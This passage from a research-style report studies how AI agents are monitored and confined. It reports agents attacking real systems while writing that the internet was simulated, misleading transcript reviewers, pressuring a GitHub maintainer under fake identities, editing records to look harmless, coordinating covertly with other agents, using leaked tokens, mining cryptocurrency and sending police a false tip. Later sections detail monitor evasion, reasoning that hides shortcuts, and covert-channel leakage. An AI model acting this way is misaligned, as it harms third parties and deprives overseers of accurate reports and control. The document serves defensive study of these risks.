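| Hacking classifiers, reading actions only | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| New live blocking monitors | Caught it | Caught it | Caught it |

The chance of catching an incident depends on more than the percentage of actions a monitor flags. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions, so even a 1% rate means roughly 19 flags. Whether anyone would notice them depends on how many flags the monitor raises in a harmless session of the same length. Anthropic judged that the review would probably have missed this incident.

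### Why removing the reasoning helped

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that the internet it had reached was simulated. The reviewing model accepted this and treated publishing a malicious package as a permitted part of an exercise. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the prompts, tool calls and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

Anthropic showed the results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified a result as real in only about 1% of cases, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the question in the rest.

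Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, but what the model wrote was a poor predictor of what it would do. The researchers reran the moment when it committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence.

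The model's answers also depended slightly on who it expected to read them. When asked whether its actions might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. This rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, but it complicates using transcripts to find out what a model is doing.

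By contrast, transcript review flagged the internal research model's incident because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote this down. Without the reasoning, the reviewer flagged nothing, perhaps because the tool calls and results didn't make it clear that anyone had been harmed. The detection was also partly luck. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the model had backed away from its target, the model backed away in only about 5.5% of the reruns. If it had continued in the original run, it might not have written any such admission.

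Newer models could mislead monitors in the same way as Mythos 5. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did this only after writing that their environment was simulated. That was true in this experiment, but a reviewer who learns to accept that explanation will also accept it when it is false.

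### How this fits with OpenAI's tests

In December 2025 OpenAI published tests of *monitorability*, or how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing. In some tests, researchers changed a prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. Monitors that read the model's reasoning usually did better than those that read only its actions. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it applies this approach to the coding agents its employees use, with a language model that reads the agents' reasoning and actions.

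OpenAI's finding is an average over many tasks, while Anthropic replayed three long transcripts. In most tasks, a model has no reason to misdescribe what it is doing, so its reasoning gives the monitor information that its actions don't, as with the research model's admission. Reasoning can help a monitor a great deal on average and still be harmful when it contains a confident mistake.

In principle, extra information should never make a monitor worse, because a monitor can always ignore it. The trouble comes from giving it the wrong weight. Suppose a monitor is deciding between a real attack and a harmless exercise, and the model has written "this is a simulation". The odds should be

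odds of a real attack = odds judging by actions alone × P(statement | real attack) / P(statement | exercise)

If the actions alone suggest a real attack with odds of 4 to 1, the monitor should assign a real attack a probability of 80%. If it treats the model's statement that the situation is simulated as 20 times as likely in an exercise as in a real attack, the odds fall to 4/20 and the probability to 17%. But if the model is equally likely to write the statement in either setting, the odds should stay at 4 to 1. Mythos 5 described real results as simulated 72% of the time, so its statement deserved very little weight.

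A developer could run the review twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would have flagged all three incidents in Anthropic's replay, but it would also cost more and raise more false alarms. If each version wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, the two together could flag up to 2%, or 20,000 in every million. The replay can't show whether the extra alarms would be worth it, because it used only transcripts in which something had gone wrong.

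Anthropic says it will make its transcript review harder to mislead. For now, it has added another classifier, instructed to look for incidents like these in its internal traffic.

### Training that teaches a model to leave things out

Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor by what it contained. Training can also cause a model to omit the part that a monitor needs.

Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty had worked. Google cites this to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

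In spring 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had made a related mistake. A fraction of its training runs had accidentally used the model's reasoning, which it tries to avoid for the same reason. It traced the problem to several configuration errors. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and added technical protections against repeating the error. The accident makes the affected models' reasoning harder to trust, though Anthropic hasn't shown that it made any model's reasoning less honest, and Google's experience doesn't establish that it did.

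The same could happen with private data. A model penalized for mentioning a patient's diagnosis might learn to use the diagnosis without mentioning it. The diagnosis would then no longer appear in the trace, but a reviewer would find it harder to tell why the assistant had, for example, booked a double appointment.

Monitors that act during training create a similar risk, because a model might learn to evade them rather than behave well. Anthropic built a version of its live blocking classifier for training environments and modified it to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

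### Blocking an action before it runs

Unlike a transcript review the next day, an action check can stop data before it leaves, provided it recognises the action in time.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an *auto mode* in which a classifier checks each proposed tool call unless an explicit rule already allows it. If the classifier denies a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. Anthropic found that the classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and expects that it would have stopped both attacks. It would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the transcript looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise and the classifier had instructions not to block intended activity in such exercises.

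In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after the classifier blocked an action. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier usually blocked too. Anthropic saw no sophisticated attempts to defeat the classifier, but didn't run enough tests to estimate how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

Repeated denials may work better than a single instruction at the start. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the message. The effect of a rule in the opening prompt of a 30-hour session could have weakened long before the agent had a chance to break it.

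After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to approve the action. If denials occurred independently, the chance of three in a row from any given point would be 0.66³, or 29%, for Mythos 5, so the user would learn of the attack almost at once. For the research model, it would be 0.07³, or about 0.03%. Real denials probably cluster, which would make three in a row more likely, but with so few denials, auto mode will still rarely ask the user.

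People are not a dependable final check either. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked for permission at each step, and Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so this isn't an error rate, but someone who has just approved a dozen may not read the next one carefully. Anthropic also says its own reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

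The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have ended all three sessions, since a single flag is enough to end one. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, most likely because the instructions described an attack. When Anthropic gave them only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns. But Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in security tests, because they would also flag the legitimate exercise. It leaves auto mode off for the same reason, so neither was running in these sessions.

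Anthropic's new live blocking monitors are designed to work in those sessions. They look for an agent that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Whether an agent has crossed a boundary is a narrower question than whether its work is harmful, and may be easier to answer when the permitted work is itself hacking.

Anthropic reports that these monitors caught the incidents reliably, but it built them after learning what had happened. Catching those incidents is a minimum requirement and doesn't show how well the monitors will detect new ones. The monitors also look for an AI system crossing a boundary. If a clinic's assistant writes "epilepsy medication review" in an approved calendar company's form, it is using a permitted connection, so a monitor for escapes wouldn't be expected to flag it.

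### Searching millions of transcripts

Before these incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished, though it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran. It began a wider search in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from security evaluations in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, and it found three incidents. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff noticed the missing set in August while collecting material for METR to review. It contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which had taken place in January, so the evidence had been on Anthropic's systems for about seven months.

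The next search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, secondary agents' logs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

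A search this large is good evidence that there were few similar break-ins, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of leak, because the first scan was designed to find agents that had reached the internet. If an agent put a patient's record in a message to another agent, the transcript might contain no web address, in which case Claude would never have reviewed it. Either stage could also miss relevant transcripts. For illustration, if the first scan escalated 90% of them and Claude recognised 90% of those, the search would find 81%. Anthropic's assessment gives no such rates for its search.

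Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases, in which models exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, got around access restrictions and used link shorteners to avoid limits in the tool they use to fetch web pages.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder. The model sent the police a tip saying it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive,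 but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. The police had not noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*), which limited the damage long before any AI monitor found the problem.

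The model put the tip's false statement in plain English in the arguments of a tool call, where an action check could have scanned it before the model submitted the form. Reviewers needed to read the transcript sooner, and someone needed to have decided that an agent shouldn't submit such forms. Neither step required a better way to interpret the model's reasoning.

The link shorteners pose a different problem for an action check because they replace a long web address with a short one that forwards visitors to the original. A check that reads only the address in the tool call can't identify the request's final destination, just as a list of approved sites couldn't in the Copilot cases. Creating the short link can also disclose information, because the shortening company receives the full original address. A monitor has to follow the link to its destination to judge the request properly,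 preferably without sending any private data.

In other cases the models used access tokens that other organisations had leaked. Mythos 5 came across working tokens in the settings of a local government's online property map and used them to query the map's server directly. It also used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the required fee. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that, in tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

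### When the network raised the alarm

Two other cases came to light through telemetry rather than transcripts.

The first took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was running security exercises with internet access deliberately switched on. On the morning of July 28, 2026, its security system detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

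In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. A human maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Later visitors to the page would have seen the edited version, which is a good reason to keep records that the agent can't change.

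One agent also left public messages on GitHub telling other agents on the same exercise how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them. AISI had set up the runs as independent tests, so there was no internal channel between the agents to monitor. A monitor that read each run separately could have seen one agent post a message and another read a web page, without connecting the two.

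The unapproved activity began on July 25, about three days before the alert from AISI's general security monitoring. AISI acknowledges that a monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor, which it chose to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions and whose traffic stands out. If the agent had sent the same material over an ordinary encrypted connection to GitHub, which the exercise allowed, it might have attracted no attention.

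The second case concerns ROME, an agent that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were training to carry out tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report on the model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic probed the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

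The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a *reverse SSH tunnel*, an outgoing connection that lets a computer outside the network reach back in. It had also used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither the tunnel nor the mining was part of any task it had been given.

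The training records contained the tool calls responsible, but nobody had been looking for them there. Researchers usually follow a training run through measures such as how many tasks the model completes, and these can keep improving while an agent also does something unrelated to its tasks. The researchers used the time and machine identified by the firewall to find the relevant part of an enormous set of records, where the tool calls explained the traffic. They needed both sources, since encrypted traffic alone doesn't show which step of which task produced it.

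Telemetry has an advantage if a model may be misaligned, because an agent can't prevent a firewall alert by writing that the internet is simulated. But the firewall only raises an alert if it classifies the connection as suspicious. AISI's and Alibaba's alarms both came from traffic that was conspicuous on their networks, and a few bits hidden in an approved request would not have triggered either one.

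### How far to trust a developer's account

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems. Some of it is unflattering, which is a reason to take it seriously. One company reported that its transcript review flagged only 1% of the actions in its worst incident, which it would be unlikely to disclose if it just wanted to reassure the public. But outsiders can rarely check the transcripts or find out how many other tests a company ran before choosing which to describe.

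In July, Anthropic wrote that the models in the first three incidents had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Its researchers had made much the same error as the monitor. The September assessment relied heavily on language models to classify what Claude had written, and staff couldn't check every classification. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between two versions of an experiment than in any single rate, so the jump from 1% to 50% is firmer evidence than either number alone.

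Descriptions of tests can overstate what was tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), first published on April 7, discussed attempts to defeat the company's monitoring system. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that these attempts had tested only one key component of the system. Even if a component withstands an attack, an earlier filter may fail to pass it the relevant transcript, as happened with the records that the first search missed.

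METR, which has had more access than most outsiders, published a review in October 2026 of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It considered the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

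METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to get past it.

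## Limiting what can leave: covert-channel methods applied to AI agents

A monitor that judges what an agent is doing can miss harm it wasn't built to recognise, or be fooled by a misleading explanation. Some researchers instead restrict where information can go, whatever the agent writes. An early attempt, Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), defines an "AI confinement problem" and proposes a protocol for keeping a superintelligent system in a more secure environment. Slides by Babcock, which cite that paper, describe the strictest possible policy, which is to ask the system only a few multiple-choice questions. The answers to ten questions with four options each carry at most 20 bits, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Few people would want an assistant that worked like this, but some recent designs use the same restriction at selected points inside an ordinary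 agent.

### Labels and a rule at the exit

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before anything leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. Suppose the clinic in the earlier example labels the mother's record and her doctor's free appointments like this:

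readers(record) = {mother, clinic}

readers(free slots) = {mother, son, clinic, calendar company}

Once the model has read both, anything it writes gets a label that combines the two, known as their *join*. For lists of readers, the join is the overlap:

readers(output) = readers(record) ∩ readers(free slots) = {mother, clinic}

Before a tool call goes out, ordinary software compares this list with the recipients. The calendar company isn't on it, so the software blocks the entry that mentions epilepsy. It would block a paraphrase too, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. The clinic would have to check replies too, because the son isn't allowed to read the record.

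Unfortunately, the same rule would also block "Thursday at 2:30". The software can't tell which parts of the input a model used, so it assumes the model used everything. Once the assistant reads the record, the software treats all the assistant's later output as equally secret. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that this *label creep* can make agents unusable.

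FIDES reduces label creep by hiding data from the main model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, the software can store it in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without receiving its contents. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a *quarantined* model, which has no access to tools, and limit the answer to a fixed type such as yes or no. At the clinic, the main model could check whether the patient needs a double slot and receive one bit instead of the diagnosis. The clinic could then write a policy that lets this one bit reach the calendar company.

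To stop prompt injection, FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. Anything that depends even partly on untrusted data gets the untrusted label. If the assistant reads a referral letter from outside the clinic, the software can then block consequential actions such as sending an email.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, combines the two kinds of label so that a tool may send data out if the recipients are allowed to read it *or* if the decision to send it involved no untrusted data. The second condition assumes that an agent nobody has hijacked discloses things only on purpose. This is a reasonable defence against prompt injection, but it doesn't protect against a careless or misaligned agent. The mother's record is the clinic's own trusted data, so this rule would let the assistant send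 her diagnosis to the calendar company. To prevent that, the clinic would need to require in every case that the recipients be allowed to read the data.

Even then, some information could escape. Costa and colleagues prove that their system can guarantee *explicit secrecy*, meaning that secret data doesn't flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. An observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Noninterference, a stricter guarantee, would prevent this, but they consider it too restrictive because an agent that had read a secret could hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see. They also leave out timing and packet length. Because they assume that the main model is trustworthy, they don't consider one that deliberately exploits these gaps.

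### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks turned off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

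The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right. A clinic wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use, so it would have to distrust every field an outsider can write to.

The share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them shows the cost:

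| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four task types, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES 50%. FIDES did better than an ordinary agent under the same rules except on travel tasks, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

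Better models can't remove all the loss, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The software can't distinguish this from a prompt injection, so it blocked the payments and account changes that followed.

### CaMeL and the gap between agents

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and how to use the results. A quarantined model handles untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. Planted text can influence which of the program's existing branches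 runs, but it can't add a step.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance, but this may understate the loss in performance. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%, and FIDES reduced it by more than that on banking and Slack tasks with GPT-4o.

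CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee fails when several agents work together. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a coordinating agent had the results summarised, and a third agent sent the message. Text that an attacker had planted in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the planted text as part of the user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

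Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this weakness *boundary laundering*. They prove that any system with two or more agents and a source of untrusted data has it if the agents can freely put results into one another's instructions.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The instruction may not depend on the result of any tool call. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the instruction but not the values. For example, the clinic's assistant would send the instruction "check this patient's cover" and put the name and policy number in the values. The interpreter enforces this split and keeps each value's label attached.

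The researchers tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly all the successful attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that in a large earlier test, attackers who adapted their methods beat every frontier model. This benchmark leaves little room for improvement on the newest models, so the best argument for using multi-CaMeL with them is its guarantee.

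On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, using CaMeL separately in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Multi-CaMeL can enforce rules about who may read which data, but all these tests ran without such rules, and nobody has published results with them. The tests show that multi-CaMeL can keep an attacker from taking over a plan, but not how well it would stop an assistant from carelessly including a whole medical record in the values.

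### A monitor at a single exit

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for catching data hidden in harmless-looking messages to approved recipients. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the system, and ran the tests, so independent results would be valuable.

All outgoing text passes through one exit, where a monitor runs a fixed series of checks that can let a message through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. An early step, normalisation, puts text into a standard form and removes variations that a human reader wouldn't notice. Stricter settings also standardise word choice and grammar. Normalisation is a modern form of Lampson's masking, because software outside the agent determines part of what the recipient sees. If a check fails while it is enforcing a rule, the monitor cancels the message.

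The monitor also keeps a budget of suspect bits for each destination. It estimates how much hidden information a message could contain, subtracts that from the budget and refills the budget at a fixed rate. Suppose the calendar company's budget holds 100 bits and refills by 10 bits an hour. A random-looking string of 15 characters could carry up to 6 × 15 = 90 bits. The first string would go through and leave 10 bits, so a second would have to wait eight hours. The estimate is deliberately high, so ordinary booking references would also use up the budget.

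To measure what still gets through, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide random bits in text, images or sound, and matching programs that try to recover them. The leftover capacity, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the mutual information I(X;Y) between the hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y, corrected because small samples bias the estimate upward.

By default, the monitor enforces only its safest changes and records what its other checks would have done, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. In this mode, it removed an average of 60.2% of the capacity of the text and timing channels. It flagged all nine text methods with published default results, but blocked five completely and did not block the other four at all. With every check enforced, it removed 100% of that capacity.

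That 100% is weaker than it sounds. Capacity is a maximum over everything a sender could do, but Metere measured particular senders with particular receivers, and a receiver can miss information that a message contains:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; delivered message) ≤ capacity

A measured value of zero therefore shows that these receivers learned nothing, but another receiver might learn something, or a sender who had studied the monitor might get information past it. Metere encourages others to add new methods to the test. Metere also acknowledges that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

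### A shared resource matrix for the clinic

The clinic can't limit what leaves through a channel it doesn't know about. It can adapt Kemmerer's shared resource matrix to find these channels. In the version below, the last column comes from the second pass, which looks for indirect readers.

| Channel | Who can write or change it | Who can read it directly | Who might learn of it indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
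| Words of the reply | Assistant | Son, clinic | Later sessions that load the chat |
| Size and timing of the reply | Assistant, model's developer | Son, anyone on the network path | Anyone who obtains network records |
| "Reason" field in the calendar | Assistant, clinic staff | Calendar company, clinic staff | Anyone who obtains the company's logs |
| Time and length of the appointment | Assistant, clinic staff | Son, calendar company | Other patients, who see which slots are free |
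| Choice and order of tool calls | Assistant | Any gateway that routes them | Each tool's provider, from the calls it receives |
| Message to the insurance agent | Assistant | That agent's operator | Son, if the answer affects the reply |
| Memory note | Assistant | Later sessions | Son, through a later reply |
| Log entries | Assistant, clinic's software | Staff at each company | Anyone who finds an exposed log |

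Outsiders can influence the assistant, which can write to every channel. Someone who sends a referral letter with planted instructions might therefore be able to use any channel without direct access to it.

The appointment's length is the easiest channel to overlook. If only patients who have just started certain drugs get double slots, the length reveals something about the diagnosis even when the "reason" field is empty. The clinic could make the length less revealing by also giving double slots for many common reasons.

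The clinic can also use the matrix to find channels it doesn't need. It can delete the "reason" field and replace the message to the insurance agent with a form for the patient's name and policy number. Neither change depends on software recognising a diagnosis. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, uses fixed forms like this along with padded messages, fixed time windows and rate limits. Its stated aim is to shrink covert channels to a level that operators can monitor, because it can't eliminate them.

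### Testing the classical lessons

*Listing the channels* is still useful, but an agent that can write code or open web pages may create channels that aren't on the list, as agents did on GitHub in the UK test. An operator should therefore block everything by default and allow only the channels it has listed.

*Limiting capacity* also carries over, but limits from the 1980s would be too high for an agent that runs for days. At the Orange Book's auditing threshold of 0.1 bits per second, a 30-hour session could leak 10,800 bits, enough for 84 encryption keys of 128 bits each. Metere's budget would also add up over time. In the example above, it would allow each destination 100 bits at the start and another 300 over 30 hours. An operator needs a limit on the total for the whole task as well as on the rate for each destination.

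Ordinary language can also carry far more information than a timing signal. If 50 words in a reply each have one equally natural alternative, the choice of words could carry 50 bits. A sender who can choose only between a short and a long delay can send at most one bit per reply. Standardising the wording removes some of this capacity, but it can't remove choices that affect the meaning. If the assistant may offer any of eight free appointments, its choice can carry three bits, and the son needs to know which one it chose. The clinic could close this channel by having ordinary software always offer the earliest suitable slot.

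A small budget may also fail to prevent serious harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that an ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a file, whereas a capable agent might choose exactly that part. If the agent and the recipient both know which fact matters, the agent has to send only its value. Limiting capacity then prevents harm only if the limit is lower than the uncertainty about that fact. For a condition that one patient in 100 has, the uncertainty is

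H = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

A limit of one bit would be about 12 times too high. This strengthens the case for Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion. It also means a clinic can't rely on a limit to protect a diagnosis and needs to keep it away from any agent that doesn't need it. *Despite Instructions* (2026), a preprint from September, reports that some frontier agents formed hidden channels without being taught to, even though they were instructed to keep the information confidential.

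*Fixed schedules* carry over to AI agents almost unchanged, because they work the same way whether a person, a program or a language model sends the messages. In Metere's tests, rounding the times at which messages left still left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a constant rate closed it. Fixed schedules delay messages, which users notice more in a live conversation than in an overnight job.

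*Independent audit* is more important now that agents can mislead reviewers, and a monitor at the exit can provide a record that the agent can't change. Auditors also need to follow information that changes form. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an audit tool that traces how data influences an agent through paraphrases, decisions and memory. On 400 test scenarios, it was substantially better than FIDES at detecting when data from a given source had reached a given exit. It runs after the event, so it can help an investigator find a leak but can't stop one.

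*Static code analysis*, checking a program without running it, mostly doesn't carry over to AI agents. An analyst could read the source code of a 1980s program and find the line that opened a file when a secret bit was 1. A language model learns its behaviour from training, so its code contains no such line. Schroeder de Witt argues that learned agents generally have no complete specification to check them against.

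Analysts can still check the ordinary software around the model, including the code that enforces FIDES's rules. They can inspect a CaMeL plan before it runs, though this doesn't explain why the model chose it. They can also change a secret and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, as in the earlier experiment on mental-health diagnoses. Such tests can reveal leaks but can't rule them out.

Mythos 5's reasoning helped convince a reviewer that a real attack was an exercise, a problem auditors didn't face in the 1980s because the systems they examined didn't explain themselves. Rules based on labels avoid this problem, but exceptions to those rules can bring it back. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), an agent that has read a protected record can release text only if a separate model finds the text unrelated to the record. This model is harder to mislead because it sees only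 the protected records and the proposed text, and the reported leak rates are very low, but the decision to release text still depends on a language model.

*Agent libOS* (2026) limits the damage from such mistakes by letting a classifier block a release or refer it for further review, but never approve one. Each approval covers one recipient and one exact piece of content, and works only once. These limits wouldn't help the clinic after delivery, because the system can't control what the calendar company does with the data.

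### Whether strict limits make agents useless

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison on AgentDojo, where the losses look severe, is unfair. It compares a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that nobody stops. Real products often ask the user to approve consequential actions, so the approvals that strict rules make unnecessary should count as a benefit of those rules.

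They measured this on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. An ordinary agent that requested approval before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval. Adding labels and requesting approval only when an action broke a rule raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Prudentia, their new version of FIDES, reached 59.1%. It gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning.

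Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user reads the email once instead of answering ten requests. Fewer interruptions might make people read each request more carefully, but one careless approval would then let all ten actions through. The study assumed that people would stop any action caused by an attack, so it doesn't show how often they would make this mistake.

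How much strict limits hinder an agent depends mainly on whether untrusted text has to determine what it does next. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as requiring this. An assistant that books appointments can usually follow a plan fixed in advance, so strict limits should suit it fairly well. They suit a research agent much less, because it has to change its plan as it reads.

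Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. It is less clear how much preventing careless disclosure would hurt agents' performance, because the FIDES tests didn't hide data for confidentiality reasons and the multi-CaMeL tests had no rules about who could read data. The closest comparison is AgentLeak's prototype filter, which removed most internal leaks in a small test and lowered task completion by only about five percentage points.

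A research agent could stay more useful if strict limits applied only after it opened private data. It could browse freely until then, and afterwards ask the user before sending anything to a new address. This rule would have stopped the request in Radware's ShadowLeak test or shown it to the user for approval. It would also interrupt an employee who wanted the agent to look up something mentioned in an email.
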